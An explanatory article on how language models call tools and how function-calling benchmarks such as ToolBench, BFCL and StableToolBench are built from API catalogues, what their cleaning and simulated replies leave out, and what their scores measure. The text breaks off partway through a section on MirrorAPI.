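# How benchmarks for tool use by language models are built from API catalogues, and what they measure

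## What does a language model see when it is given a tool?

A language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it cannot look up today's exchange rate, read a company's database or move money between accounts. Developers extend it with tools, which are functions such as a search, a payment or a file deletion. The model can output a request for a function, and a surrounding program then runs it. "Tool calling" and "function calling" both refer to this practice.

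*Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) traces tool use back to systems such as WebGPT, which browsed the web for evidence, and LaMDA, which used a calculator and a translator. Around 2022 and 2023, developers mostly used prompts to steer unmodified models. Then they began to train models on examples of tool use, and ToolLLM scaled that training to thousands of real APIs (application programming interfaces). An API is a documented way for one program to request a service from another, and most tools do little more than call one.

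### The loop

The model never runs anything itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, describes tool use as a contract in which the application specifies the available operations and the model decides when to request one. The exchange runs as follows:

1. The program sends the model the user's request, together with a definition of every tool on offer.
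2. The model writes either an ordinary answer or a structured call, which consists of a tool's name and a set of arguments.
3. The program reads the call, runs the function and collects the result.
4. The program sends the conversation back to the model with the call and the result added.
5. The model answers the user or writes another call, and in the second case the program returns to step 3.

OpenAI's *Function calling*, the equivalent guide for the GPT models, describes the same cycle. It adds that a model may write several calls in one turn, and that by default it decides whether to call any tool. Abstention means making no call, either because no tool fits or because the user left out something necessary.

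In step 1, the model receives text. OpenAI's software inserts the definitions into the system message, the block of instructions at the head of a conversation, and OpenAI bills them as input tokens (tokens are the word fragments in which a model reads and writes). Anthropic's software similarly assembles a prompt from a sentence announcing the tools, formatting instructions, the definitions and any instructions the developer has added, according to Anthropic's *Define tools*. The model doesn't see the code behind the tool, so it can find out that a description is out of date only from the results that come back.

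The exception is a few common operations, such as running shell commands and editing files, for which Anthropic publishes its own tool definitions and trains Claude on thousands of successful runs with them. Anthropic reports that Claude calls these tools more reliably than a custom tool that does the same job. So a model can know things about a familiar tool that aren't in the tool's definition.

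### A definition, field by field

Suppose a banking app offers its assistant a tool named `send_payment`. The definition might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "send_payment",
  "description": "Sends money from the user's account to a saved recipient. Use only when the user has asked for a payment. The transfer is immediate and final.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
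      "recipient_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Identifier of a saved recipient, e.g. rcp_1042. Not a name."
      },
      "amount": {
        "type": "number",
        "description": "Amount in euros or dollars, e.g. 12.50. Not in cents."
      },
      "currency": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["EUR", "USD"],
        "description": "Currency of the amount."
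      },
      "note": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Message for the recipient.",
        "default": ""
      }
    },
    "required": ["recipient_id", "amount", "currency"]
  }
}
```

The model copies the `name` into its call, and the program uses it to find the right function. The `description` is free prose. The `input_schema` field, which OpenAI calls `parameters`, contains the schema, the machine-readable part of the definition. The schema follows JSON Schema, a standard vocabulary for describing data in JSON, the notation of braces and quotation marks above.

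The schema lists four parameters under `properties` and gives each a type. A string is written in quotation marks and a number is not, so `40` is a valid amount and `"40"` is not. The `enum` is a closed list of permitted values, so this tool cannot make a payment in pounds. The `required` line names three parameters, which makes `note` optional. The `default` records the value that applies when the model leaves `note` out. In JSON Schema this keyword is only information, so the program has to fill in the empty text. Leaving out `note` therefore has the same effect as sending an empty one.

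If the user asks the assistant to send 40 euros to rcp_1042, a correct call is:

```json
{
  "name": "send_payment",
  "arguments": {"recipient_id": "rcp_1042", "amount": 40, "currency": "EUR"}
}
```

### What a program can check and what only prose conveys

The program can check a call's arguments against the schema before running the call. This check covers part of what a caller needs to know about `send_payment`, and the rest is in the descriptions.

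| Part of the call | The schema lets a program check | Only the prose conveys |
|---|---|---|
| The call as a whole | The three required parameters are present | When to use the tool; that the money leaves at once and for good |
| `recipient_id` | It is a string | It is a saved identifier, so "Maria" will not do |
| `amount` | It is a number | The unit is euros or dollars, so 4000 means four thousand and not forty |
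| `currency` | It is EUR or USD | It applies to the amount |
| `note` | It is a string, if present | The recipient will read it |

Developers can write schemas that rule out a few more bad calls. JSON Schema can set a minimum for `amount`, which would prevent negative payments, and since the summer of 2026 the most widely shared standard for tool definitions has accepted conditions and alternatives between groups of parameters. OpenAI advises developers to choose parameters that make a nonsensical call impossible to write. For instance, a light switch with separate `on` and `off` parameters allows a call that sets both to true. But no schema can catch a payment of 400 when the user asked for 40, because both are valid numbers.

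The model learns the rest from the tool's written description, and Anthropic calls detailed descriptions by far the most important factor in how well tools perform. Its guide compares two definitions of a tool that looks up share prices. The poor one describes the tool in a single short sentence. The good one adds that the symbol must belong to a company on a major US exchange and that the price is the latest trade in dollars, and it explains when to use the tool. The types are identical in both, so a program checking calls against the schema would treat the two tools alike. OpenAI suggests checking whether an intern could use the function correctly given only the definition.

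Some mistakes surface only when the program tries to run the call. The bank's records will show that rcp_9999 does not exist, and the program can return that message as the tool's result so that the model can correct itself and try again. A payment of 400 euros to a real recipient returns a success message.

### Constrained decoding

Models used to get the format of a tool call wrong fairly often, for example by leaving out a bracket, putting a number in quotation marks, or using a parameter that does not exist. Constrained decoding removes these errors. A model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary before the software draws the next one. Without constrained decoding, the software may draw any of them.

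*Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) gives the general procedure. Given the text so far, s₁ … sᵢ, and a vocabulary of tokens t₁ … tₙ, a checker tests whether the text would still satisfy the constraints with each token tⱼ added. It returns a mask m, in which mⱼ is 1 if the token passes and 0 if it fails. The software then sets the probability pⱼ of every failing token to zero, rescales the rest so that the new probability of tⱼ is mⱼpⱼ / Σₖ mₖpₖ, and draws the next token from the result. The remaining tokens keep the relative probabilities the model gave them, so the mask adds no information about what the user wants.

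For tool calls, the constraint is the schema. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), the company's software converts the schema into a grammar and recalculates which tokens are permitted after each token. In a call to `send_payment`, once the model has written the opening quotation mark of the currency, it can choose only tokens that lead to EUR or USD. It cannot write the closing brace until all three required parameters have appeared. On OpenAI's own test of complicated schemas, a 2024 model matched the schema 93% of the time through training alone and 100% with the constraint.

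In OpenAI's implementation, called strict mode for tools, the developer must list every parameter as required and forbid extra ones, so an optional parameter such as `note` has to accept null because the model can't omit it. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* promises no missing keys and no invalid enum values, except when the model refuses a request on safety grounds or reaches its length limit before finishing.

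The constraint guarantees that a call has a valid form, but not that its values are correct. Suppose a payment tool accepts only EUR and USD, the user asks for a payment of 40 pounds, and the model starts a call anyway. Without the constraint, the model might write GBP, and the program would reject the call. With the constraint, it has to write EUR or USD, so the program pays out 40 of the wrong currency and cannot detect the error.

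A model may make up a value when the user leaves out required information. If the user says only "pay rcp_1042", the schema still requires an amount, so a model that has begun the call must produce some number. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* describes a milder case, in which a Claude model with a weather tool may fill in New York when the user doesn't name a place. The model should ask for the missing information, but a badly designed constraint can prevent that too. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) points out that when developers restrict a model's output to a list of ten tool names, they are most likely to exclude the option of naming no tool.

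Experiments support the distinction between form and content. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five small models, with 0.6 to 4 billion weights, on 14 tasks with and without the constraint. The constraint raised the share of outputs that fitted the schema to 100% for every model, from between 78.6% and 100% without it. Some of the newly valid outputs were also correct. Two models had written the prices on a receipt as text, and when the constraint forced them to write numbers, the numbers were right. Another task needed two calls, a web search and then an email. The smallest model wrote only the search, with or without the constraint, because the schema required only at least one call. A different model made both calls and earned full marks for an email whose body read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5.", because the marking checked only whether parameters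 were present.

Fourteen hand-made tasks are a small sample, and these models are far smaller than the leading ones. The constraint should matter less as models get better at the format unaided. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found this on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used benchmark. The Llama and Mistral models it tested already wrote valid calls every time, and adding the constraint changed their accuracy by 0.0 percentage points.

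Stronger models show the same gap in a related task, extracting facts from documents into a fixed schema. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models in *The Structured Output Benchmark*. GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, fitted the schema in 99.3% of cases but got 79.8% of the values exactly right. Part of that gap is a matter of wording, because the strict marking counted "United States" as wrong where the stored answer was "American". *ExtractBench* (2026) found that accuracy sometimes fell when the schema was large and the software enforced it at every token.

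### Catalogues, a common standard and the demand for a score

An API catalogue lists callable services with their documentation. Each entry typically gives a name, an explanation and a set of parameters. A tool definition has the same parts, so benchmark builders draw on these catalogues.

Tools also have a common format, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems. Anthropic introduced it on 25 November 2024 and the Linux Foundation now hosts it, according to Forkast's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*; before that, developers wrote separate code to connect each model to each service. An MCP server is a program that offers tools. The application sends it a `tools/list` request and gets back the tools' definitions, then sends a `tools/call` request with a tool's name and arguments and gets back a result or an error. Model Context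 Protocol (2026), the announcement of the current version, reports close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits.

The Model Context Protocol leaves much of a tool's definition to whoever writes the server. Its specification requires a valid schema for every tool, but the description is optional, as are annotations about the tool's behaviour, which applications should not trust by default. Names must be unique only within one server, so a model connected to two servers may be given two tools named `search`. The current version also drops the built-in memory of earlier calls. If a shop's server needs to keep track of a basket, it returns an identifier that the model must copy exactly into each later call, as it does with `recipient_id`. In everyday use, a model is therefore given definitions of very uneven quality, written by people who had no contact with its developers.

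A developer choosing between models needs to know how often each will pick the right tool and fill in its parameters correctly. Small differences matter because tasks chain calls. If each call succeeds 95% of the time, ten independent calls all succeed only about 60% of the time. Evaluators also want to know whether a model that fails a long task lacked the ability to do it or only made the calls incorrectly. *BFCL* in Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests for language models, is meant to let evaluators check for tool-calling problems before they move on to harder tasks. One item is a question about the probability of getting exactly five sixes in 20 rolls of a die that lands on six 60% of the time. The model gets one tool, `calc_binomial_probability`, with parameters `n`, `k` and `p`. The stored right answer, or reference call, is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`. The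 model only has to find the three numbers in the question and assign each to the right parameter, without calculating the probability itself.

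## How is a catalogue of APIs turned into a benchmark?

The question about the loaded die is one item among thousands in BFCL. Every item needs a request, one or more tools and a reference call, and builders produce such items in bulk from API catalogues. Most builders follow the same procedure, although few carry out every step:

1. Collect entries from a catalogue.
2. Drop the entries that don't work.
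3. Correct the documentation and put it into one format.
4. Choose one tool or a small group of tools.
5. Write a request that needs those tools.
6. Store the reference call, or a sequence of them.
7. Add distractors, which are tools that the request doesn't need.
8. Check the finished item by machine or by hand.

The tools come before the request in this procedure, and that order affects what the finished benchmark can test.

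### One item, step by step

Suppose a catalogue lists a banking tool as `transfer_v2`, with the description "Makes a transfer" and three required parameters, `rcp`, `amt` and `cur`. The builders send a test call and keep the entry because the call works. The test also shows that the service treats an `amt` of 40 as 40 euros, not 40 cents, so they add this to the description. They rename the tool `send_payment`, give its parameters clearer names and write the entry as a standard definition.

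Next, the builders give the definition to a language model and prompt it for a request that needs this tool and states a value for every required parameter. The model generates, "Send 40 euros to the saved recipient rcp_1042." They can fill in the reference call almost mechanically, using `send_payment` with the arguments `rcp_1042`, `40` and `EUR`.

The benchmark's builders also accept the same call with an empty `note`. They add two other banking tools, `request_payment` and `get_exchange_rate`, as distractors, and a reviewer confirms that neither could fulfil the request.

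A real customer would more likely write "pay Maria back for dinner". The assistant would then have to look up Maria's identifier with another tool and ask how much the dinner cost. The benchmark item only requires the model to pick the payment tool out of three and copy three values into the right fields.

### ToolBench

*ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) built ToolBench to train and test open models on a wide range of real services, using ChatGPT for nearly all of the work. Later benchmark builders have both borrowed from ToolBench and criticised it.

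Qin and colleagues used RapidAPI as their catalogue. It is an online marketplace where developers offer services to other developers. A service usually has several endpoints, which are functions that can be called separately. A weather service, for instance, might have one endpoint for today's weather and another for past years. Qin and colleagues refer to a service as a tool and an endpoint as an API, but a model calls the individual endpoints.

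ToolLLM copied the documentation of 53,190 endpoints from 10,853 services, including descriptions, parameters, code samples and an example reply. It then tested the endpoints and discarded any that did not work, were consistently slow, or replied with an error message or the source code of a web page. This removed more than two thirds of the catalogue and left 16,464 endpoints from 3,451 services, in 49 categories such as sports, finance and weather.

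To produce requests, the software sampled a few endpoints and gave ChatGPT their full documentation, together with three sample requests written by human experts. ChatGPT had to return ten new requests and list the endpoints that each would need. Every request had to use several endpoints and contain the parameter values they require, which ChatGPT had to make up. For example, it had to give an exact road instead of "an address" and invent a company name instead of writing "my company". Seven of the ten requests had to be very specific, and the other three long and complicated. The software then deleted any request that relied on an endpoint outside the sample.

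The requests fall into three groups. The first is 87,413 single-tool requests, in which all the endpoints belong to one service. The other two are multi-tool requests. Services drawn at random from a marketplace rarely have anything to do with each other, so the software drew two to five services from the same category, with at most three endpoints from each, which produced 84,815 requests. It produced another 25,251 by drawing services from the same collection. Collections are narrower groupings than categories, and RapidAPI has more than 500 of them.

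The results could still be contrived. The instructions include an example request that combines basketball news, cat facts and a hotel search for a user who wants to name a newborn cat after Kobe and hold a party for it in Houston.

ChatGPT then had to solve the requests by calling the real services. In the usual method, ReAct, a model alternates between a short written thought and a call, and it never goes back. One wrong call can therefore ruin a run. Qin and colleagues replaced this with a depth-first search, which works as follows:

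1. The model makes a call and reads the reply.
2. It either continues from there or calls a special function named "Finish by Giving Up".
3. If it gives up, the software returns to an earlier point, shows the model what it has already tried there, and asks for a different step.
4. The search ends as soon as one branch reaches a final answer.

Only one valid solution is needed, and a breadth-first search would have cost more because it explores many branches side by side. In a trial with ChatGPT, the depth-first search solved 63.8% of requests. ReAct solved 35.3%, and repeated ReAct runs at the same total cost as the depth-first search solved 44.5%.

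Qin and colleagues kept only the requests for which ChatGPT found a solution, and used the resulting 126,486 pairs of requests and solutions as training data. This excluded about a third of the requests, which were either too hard for a 2023 model or impossible to fulfil.

Qin and colleagues stored no reference calls for the test, because the services on RapidAPI change over time and a request can have countless valid solutions. They had a model judge whether each run had succeeded. Changes in the live services later led other researchers to build StableToolBench, which uses simulated tools.

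### What cleaning removes

A model can fail an item because a tool is broken. Builders clean their catalogues to prevent this, some much more thoroughly than ToolBench.

He, Dai and colleagues (2025) also started from RapidAPI for *TRAJECT-Bench*, but used only ten domains, including travel, finance and music. They ran each tool with various combinations of parameters and discarded those that returned errors or nothing useful. They then added what they learned from these calls to the tools' descriptions. For example, one tool's description was just "Get price (symbol)". The new description added that the tool returns at most 50 items per page and that each reply gives a price, a currency and a time.

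He and colleagues also removed duplicates. Where several tools searched for flights in the same way, they kept one, so that only one sequence of calls would count as correct. Finally, they dropped some tools with few or no parameters to make the test harder. The finished set has 1,228 tools.

Zhong, Du and colleagues (2025) built *ComplexFuncBench* from only 43 functions, all from the travel site Booking.com. They found the published descriptions incomplete and in places wrong, and corrected them by hand. They also cleaned each item separately. Two of the functions can supply a city's coordinates, so they never appear in the same item. A hotel search for New York returned several location identifiers, for downtown, the airports and various sights. The annotators deleted all but one, because a model could reasonably have used any of them and the benchmark stores a single path.

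A catalogue can also be filtered by popularity. In *Gorilla*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built APIBench from three public collections of machine-learning models, where an "API" is the line of code that loads a particular model. The largest, Hugging Face, hosted about 203,681 models, many with little or no documentation. Patil and colleagues kept the 20 most downloaded for each type of task, 925 in all. With the other two collections, APIBench covers 1,645 calls.

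Each of these steps removes something that a deployed agent would meet:

| Cleaning step | Builders who took it | What a deployed agent would meet |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping tools that fail or respond slowly | Qin and colleagues; He and colleagues (failures only) | Outages, timeouts and error messages |
| Shortening replies of more than 1,024 tokens | Qin and colleagues | Long replies with one useful line |
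| Rewriting descriptions | He and colleagues; Zhong and colleagues | Vague, outdated or wrong descriptions |
| Keeping only popular, documented entries | Patil and colleagues | New, obscure or in-house services |
| Removing tools that overlap | He and colleagues; Zhong and colleagues | Several tools that could do the job, perhaps at different prices |
| Deleting ambiguous results | Zhong and colleagues | Several matches for one name, so that the agent has to choose or ask |
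| Dropping tools with few parameters | He and colleagues | Many simple tools |

Most of these steps make the benchmark easier than deployment, although the last one makes it harder. Cleaning also limits what we can learn when a model fails an item. If every tool works and every search returns one result, the benchmark hardly tests whether a model recovers from a failed call or notices that a name is ambiguous. *Live API-Bench* (2025) instead treats failed calls and malformed replies as problems a model should handle.

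### Fitting the request to the tools

Qin and colleagues deliberately sampled tools first, rather than thinking up a request and then searching for tools to meet it. This order let them make sure that the requests covered every endpoint and most of the useful combinations.

When people write the requests, they too start from the tools. *API-Bank* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) began with interviews of more than 500 users about what they wanted from an assistant with tools. The interviews shaped the benchmark's categories, which depend on factors such as whether a user has a few tools or hundreds and whether a request needs one call or several. Computer science students then wrote the requests. They received a random sample of tools and had to imagine a question that these tools could answer. For the harder categories, they received one to five tools and first had to decide whether a single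 need could involve all of them.

A writer who can see the tools will usually produce a request that the tools can meet. This helps because an impossible task would count against every model. Requests in ToolBench are less likely to be solvable because ChatGPT made up the parameter values, so a request may contain, for example, an email address that doesn't exist. ToolBench's model judge has separate rules for requests that no model could fulfil.

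Requests written from the documentation also tend to repeat it. ToolBench's instructions to ChatGPT describe a climate service with three functions, `get_all_climate_change_news`, `look_up_climate_today` and `historical_climate`. The example request asks for today's weather, how often it rains in Ohio in September, and news about climate change. Each part of the request corresponds to one function, so a model can find the right functions largely by matching words.

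Several benchmark builders have tried to keep requests from revealing which API they were written for. For APIBench, Patil and colleagues had GPT-4 write ten requests for each catalogue entry and told it to avoid API names and hints. This removes the most obvious clue, but GPT-4 could still see the entry's documentation when it wrote each request.

He et al. started one step earlier than most benchmark builders, with a list of things people want to do, such as monitoring a trip in real time or preparing science study materials. A model then chose tools for each task and wrote the calls, and the requests came last. Each request has two versions that need the same calls. The simple version states what the user needs, such as hotels sorted by review score, while the hard version implies it by asking for hotels "with good record". Models struggled to infer the right tools from the hard versions.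 Since the calls are the same, the wording must account for at least part of the difficulty.

In *MCP-Bench*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026) removed even more of the wording. They argue that the tools in earlier benchmarks, including ToolBench and the third version of BFCL, were not designed to work together, so the tasks have few steps or combine tools artificially. They instead used 28 live MCP servers with 250 tools. The tools on one server usually complement each other. For instance, a server for scientific computing can load data, multiply matrices and plot the result.

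The model o4-mini looked for chains of tools in which one tool's output could be the next one's input, and wrote tasks around these chains. An automatic filter then scored each task out of ten and kept only those with at least 9 for solvability and 5 for practical use. Finally, a model rewrote each remaining task as a conversational request without tool names or steps, keeping all the numbers that the tools would need.

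In one of the 104 finished tasks, a user is studying why a type of melanoma becomes resistant to treatment. The user asks how common the relevant mutation is, and wants five influential papers, the trials that are now recruiting patients, and the ten most recent reports of serious side effects. Wang and colleagues list 21 tools that could help. Rewriting removed the tools' names from the request, but the tools still determined what the user would ask. Most of the request is for the kind of thing that one of them returns, such as a paper, a trial or a report on a drug.

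*Live API-Bench* reverses the order by starting with queries and deriving the tools from them. The queries are written in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and they run on real databases and return a known answer. A model may need up to eight calls in a row to reach that answer, and a program can check whether its final answer is right. The task is solvable here too, because the tools are pieces of an existing solution.

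### Reference calls and checking

Choosing the tools first also makes the reference call easy to produce. In APIBench, GPT-4 wrote each request from a catalogue entry, and that entry is stored as the answer, so nobody has to solve the request. This works well for single calls with few arguments. For longer tasks, someone has to determine the order of the calls and which result goes into which parameter.

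Zhong and colleagues first had GPT-4o write 1,000 travel requests and try to solve them. Its API calls contained severe errors, including wrong values and wrong ordering, and many attempts failed at the first step. Annotators selected 100 of the better attempts, and a senior annotator corrected them by adding missing details to the requests, inserting or deleting calls, and reducing each solution to the shortest one that worked.

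GPT-4o wrote nine variants of each corrected request, changing the places and conditions, and junior annotators filled in the new values. The benchmark therefore has 1,000 items, with about five calls each, but only 100 distinct sequences of calls. A model that fails one request will probably fail several of its variants, so the score is less certain than it would be with 1,000 independent items.

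He and colleagues used a graph to build long sequences of tool calls. Each tool is a point, and an arrow leads from tool A to tool B if B can use something that A returns. For example, an arrow leads from a tool that returns airport codes to one that looks up an airport by its code. People then picked sensible routes through the graph, such as from a city to a hotel and from the hotel to its details, and recorded which output fills which parameter. A model added the specific values and wrote the requests. For calls that do not depend on each other, the model proposed the whole set. Both kinds of request went through automatic checks and human review, and the benchmark has 5,670 requests.

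Wang and colleagues gave a model judge the analysis of how the tools depend on each other as a reference, rather than storing fixed calls. People also checked that the tasks were realistic and could be carried out.

Human work limits the size of a benchmark. For API-Bank, engineers spent 98 working days programming 73 tools. Two students had to agree on each dialogue and two more people checked it, at an average cost of $8 per dialogue. Li and colleagues discarded 86 of the 400 dialogues, and the remaining 314 contain 753 API calls. For a larger training set, they had ChatGPT generate dialogues at about 10 cents each.

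A builder with a fixed budget has to choose between including many tools and checking the data carefully. ToolBench covers over 200 times as many endpoints as API-Bank has tools, but most of its requests were never read by a person. API-Bank has better reference answers but covers only eight domains.

### Distractors and missing tools

A model given a single tool only has to fill in the parameters. If it is also given distractors, which are tools the task doesn't need, it has to choose the right tool too. Wang and colleagues connect the model to ten servers that the task doesn't need, which adds over 100 tools. In the harder parts of API-Bank, the model starts without a list of tools. It has to describe what it needs in a few keywords, and a search function returns the tool whose documentation matches best.

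Adding distractors can also make an old benchmark harder. *RGFC* (2026) takes items from BFCL and two other collections, converts them to one format, and deletes those with broken schemas, ambiguous answers or more than one call. It then adds other tools from the same collection alongside the right one, up to 500 tools for BFCL and 3,000 for one of the other collections.

A distractor should not be able to fulfil the request, which is hard to guarantee in a large catalogue. Qin and colleagues normally gave each model the small set of endpoints from which ChatGPT had written the request. When they instead gave their own trained model the five best matches from a search of the catalogue, its success rate rose slightly, from 66.7% to 67.3%. They explain that the search often found similar endpoints that worked better than the original ones. A benchmark that accepted only the original endpoints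 would have marked these choices as errors.

If builders write every request to fit a tool, the benchmark has no items where the model should refrain from calling one, so a model that always calls a tool is never wrong to do so. To test abstention, builders need to add separate items in which the request doesn't match the available tools.

One category of BFCL has 240 items in which the offered tool does not fit the request, so the model should not call it. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) tested three models on these items, each trained on a different small dataset, and they made 17, 11 and 6 unnecessary calls. In one item, the request is to find out about traffic laws in Texas, and one of the models called `lawsuit_search`, which finds court cases. All of the errors involved a tool whose name or parameters overlapped with the request,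 so the difficulty of such a category depends on how closely its builders match the wrong tool to the request.

### How BFCL grew

BFCL has added new kinds of items over four versions, and several fill gaps in the basic procedure. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) write in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* that two difficulties had prevented a standard benchmark: telling when a call is valid and collecting varied functions from real use. They check the structure of most calls instead of running them. According to their summary for lay readers, this lets the benchmark grow to thousands of functions, since nobody has to keep those functions working.

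Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the software page of the Berkeley project behind the benchmark, lists what each version added, and Gorilla gives the release dates of the later ones in its news log:

| Version | Main addition | Where the items come from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single requests that need one or more calls | Experts |
| 2 (August 2024) | More single requests, under the name "Live" | Companies and open-source contributors |
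| 3 (September 2024) | Conversations with several turns | People, using simulated systems |
| 4 (July 2025) | Web search, memory and sensitivity to format | The benchmark's own team |

Single requests come in several forms. A "simple" item offers one function and needs one call, like the question about the die. A "multiple" item offers several functions but needs only one. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) explains that a "parallel" item needs several calls to the same function, for example to get the weather in several cities, and that a "parallel multiple" item needs several calls to different functions.

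Version 2 addresses the problem of requests that repeat the documentation. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), which presents a Polish language model, describes the new items as scenarios that users submitted, in contrast to the experts' controlled examples. The report's results suggest that the user-submitted items, labelled "Live", are harder. When choosing among several functions, the Bielik models scored between 93.5% and 97.5% on the experts' items and between 69.7% and 77.2% on the corresponding Live items. The two sets also differ in their functions, so the gap can't be attributed to wording alone.

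Version 3 added tasks that take several turns. *RC-GRPO* (2026), which uses them to train models, describes 200 human-curated conversations, typically 3 to 10 turns long. The model works in a simulated file system, a mock social network, a set of mathematical functions or a support-ticket system.

*Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) describes three ways the builders also varied the basic conversations. In one variant, a necessary tool is missing until a later turn. In another, the user leaves out information that the model has to ask for. The third adds clutter, such as long files and directory listings, so the model has to find the relevant detail. The first two variants test for abstention in the middle of a task, when a model has already made several calls and may tend to make another.

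Version 4 moved further towards testing whole tasks, such as finding an answer on the web or storing facts and recalling them later. Hu and colleagues see the same shift across the field, from checking single calls to checking whether an agent completes a task.

The new items also changed what the overall score measures. *BFCL-v4*, a guide to the separate testing toolkit EvalScope, lists 22 categories in version 4. The web search and memory tasks together make up 40% of the overall score, the conversations 30%, and the experts' single requests, the users' single requests and the abstention items 10% each.

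The guide includes a short trial of the model Qwen-Plus, with ten items per category. The model scored 85% on both kinds of single request and 95% on abstention, but 37.5% on the conversations and about 36% on web search and memory. Its overall score is 52% with the official weights, but would be 68% if all five groups counted equally. A BFCL score is therefore hard to interpret without the version number, and a model that scores lower on version 4 than an older model did on version 1 may still be better at writing calls.

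## Where do the tools' replies come from, and can models tell that the tools are simulated?

BFCL's single-request tests end once the model has written its call, so the tools don't need to reply. Replies are necessary in the conversations, web searches and memory tasks of its later versions, because a model may need the result of one call to write the next. To pay Maria, for example, it must first look up her identifier and read the result. Benchmark builders have to decide what will produce these results, and their choice affects the score.

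### Four sources of replies

If a model calls `send_payment` during a test, the builders could pass the call to a live service, in this case a real bank. The reply would be fully realistic, but the money would leave the account. Tools that only look things up, such as a search for research papers, are less dangerous.

Benchmark builders could also record real calls with their results and return the recorded result whenever a model makes the same call. Replaying a payment call moves no money, and every model gets the same answer. However, a recorded payment of 40 euros doesn't provide a reply for a model that sends 41, and a stored balance stays the same after a payment.

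Another option is to write test code with its own database. The code subtracts 40 euros from a balance in the database, so a later call to check the balance returns the lower figure. BFCL's simulated file system works this way, and so do the tools that Lu, Holleis and colleagues built in *ToolSandbox*, where one call's result can depend on what another call has changed. Evaluators can then run a state check, which compares the final database with the expected one. But a programmer has to work out every rule the real bank applies.

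Finally, a language model can simulate the tool's replies. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) includes a system that does this for MCP servers. The model receives a prompt with the tool's name, description and schema and the arguments of the call, and makes up a realistic reply. This works for any documented tool without further programming, but the model may contradict its own earlier replies.

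| Source of replies | Realism | Repeatability | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live service | Real replies, including real outages | Low, because data and access change | Calls can have real effects |
| Stored replies | Real, but possibly out of date | Exact for recorded calls, and no reply to others | No effects outside the test |
| Test code with a database | Depends on how well the programmer knows the service | Exact | No effects outside the test if the code is isolated |
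| Language model | Plausible, with invented values | Varies between runs and model versions | No effects outside the test |

### Why ToolBench's scores drifted

ToolBench used live services from RapidAPI. *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of ToolBench's experiments with the same settings, months after ToolBench's release. It tested two models, each with and without depth-first search, and all four pass rates had fallen.

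The services had changed by the time Guo and colleagues called the endpoints again, and only 44.4% of the calls succeeded. Most of the others failed because the endpoint was no longer available, and some because the caller lacked authorisation. To check that missing tools could lower the scores, they made 10%, 20% and then 50% of the working tools return an error. The models solved far fewer tasks as the share of broken tools rose. A model tested in 2024 would therefore have looked worse than an equally good model tested in 2023.

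ToolBench's model judge added to the instability because it counted every task it labelled unsolvable as a pass, and these labels varied between runs. On the same 200 tasks, it labelled 23 unsolvable in a run without the search and 68 in a run with it. The pass rate was 33% without the search and 50.5% with it, even though the number of tasks judged solved fell from 19 to 17.

### StableToolBench

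StableToolBench keeps ToolBench's tasks but places a virtual server between the model and the live services. The server handles each call as follows:

1. It searches a cache for an earlier call to the same endpoint with the same arguments, and returns the stored reply if there is one.
2. Otherwise, it calls the live service.
3. If the live service fails, GPT-4 Turbo writes a reply, using the documentation and up to five recorded calls to that endpoint as examples.
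4. The server adds the new reply to the cache.

The cache held about 165,000 replies by February 2024. Guo and colleagues also fixed the list of tasks, keeping the 765 of 1,100 that a panel of three models judged solvable. With these changes, switching off half of the working tools no longer changed scores noticeably.

Much of this stability depends on the cache. When Guo and colleagues reran models whose earlier calls had helped to fill it, about 97% of the calls had a stored reply. For newer models, the share was 76% to 91%. When the cache held only the replies from ToolBench's own training and test data, the share was under 12% for every model. A new model is therefore likely to get more live or invented replies than the older models it is compared with.

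Guo and colleagues tested how realistic the simulated replies were by showing three people pairs of real and simulated replies from 70 endpoints. The annotators could not reliably tell them apart, and when they did choose, they more often picked the simulated reply as the real one. In a separate check, a person judged that 90% of 50 simulated replies reasonably followed the documentation.

These tests measure whether a reply is plausible, not whether it is true. Guo and colleagues argue that plausibility matters more, because a simulated weather service needs to return a reasonable temperature but not today's actual temperature. This argument is convincing for a single lookup but less so for a chain of calls, because the simulator may invent an identifier in a search result and then treat it as invalid in the next call.

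*Gecko* (2026) measures part of this drawback on BFCL's conversations, using a simulator designed to keep its replies consistent with earlier ones. A model judge recognised 96.7% of successful runs when the agent had used the real tools, and 91.3% when it had used simulated ones. It recognised 87.5% of failed runs in both cases. The simulated replies therefore made some successful runs look like failures.

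### MirrorAPI

In StableToolBench, GPT-4 Turbo simulates a service's replies using only the service's documentation and a few examples. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) instead trained a model to imitate real services. The researchers generated 200 calls for each working endpoint they had collected from RapidAPI and recorded the replies. To make the calls more varied, they first had a language model describe situations in which someone would use the endpoint.

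They discarded most of the failed calls but kept around 10,000 that had failed because of a missing or incorrect parameter, so that the simulator would learn to reject bad calls. GPT-4o removed replies that contradicted the documentation and wrote extra examples, especially for endpoints that had few. For about 44,000 of the call-and-reply pairs, another model wrote an explanation of how the service might have arrived at its reply. The final training set had 95,272 calls with replies, from 7,437 endpoints. The simulator, MirrorAPI, is a small open model with 7 billion weights.

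Guo and colleagues compared simulated replies with real ones using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short sequences of words two texts share:

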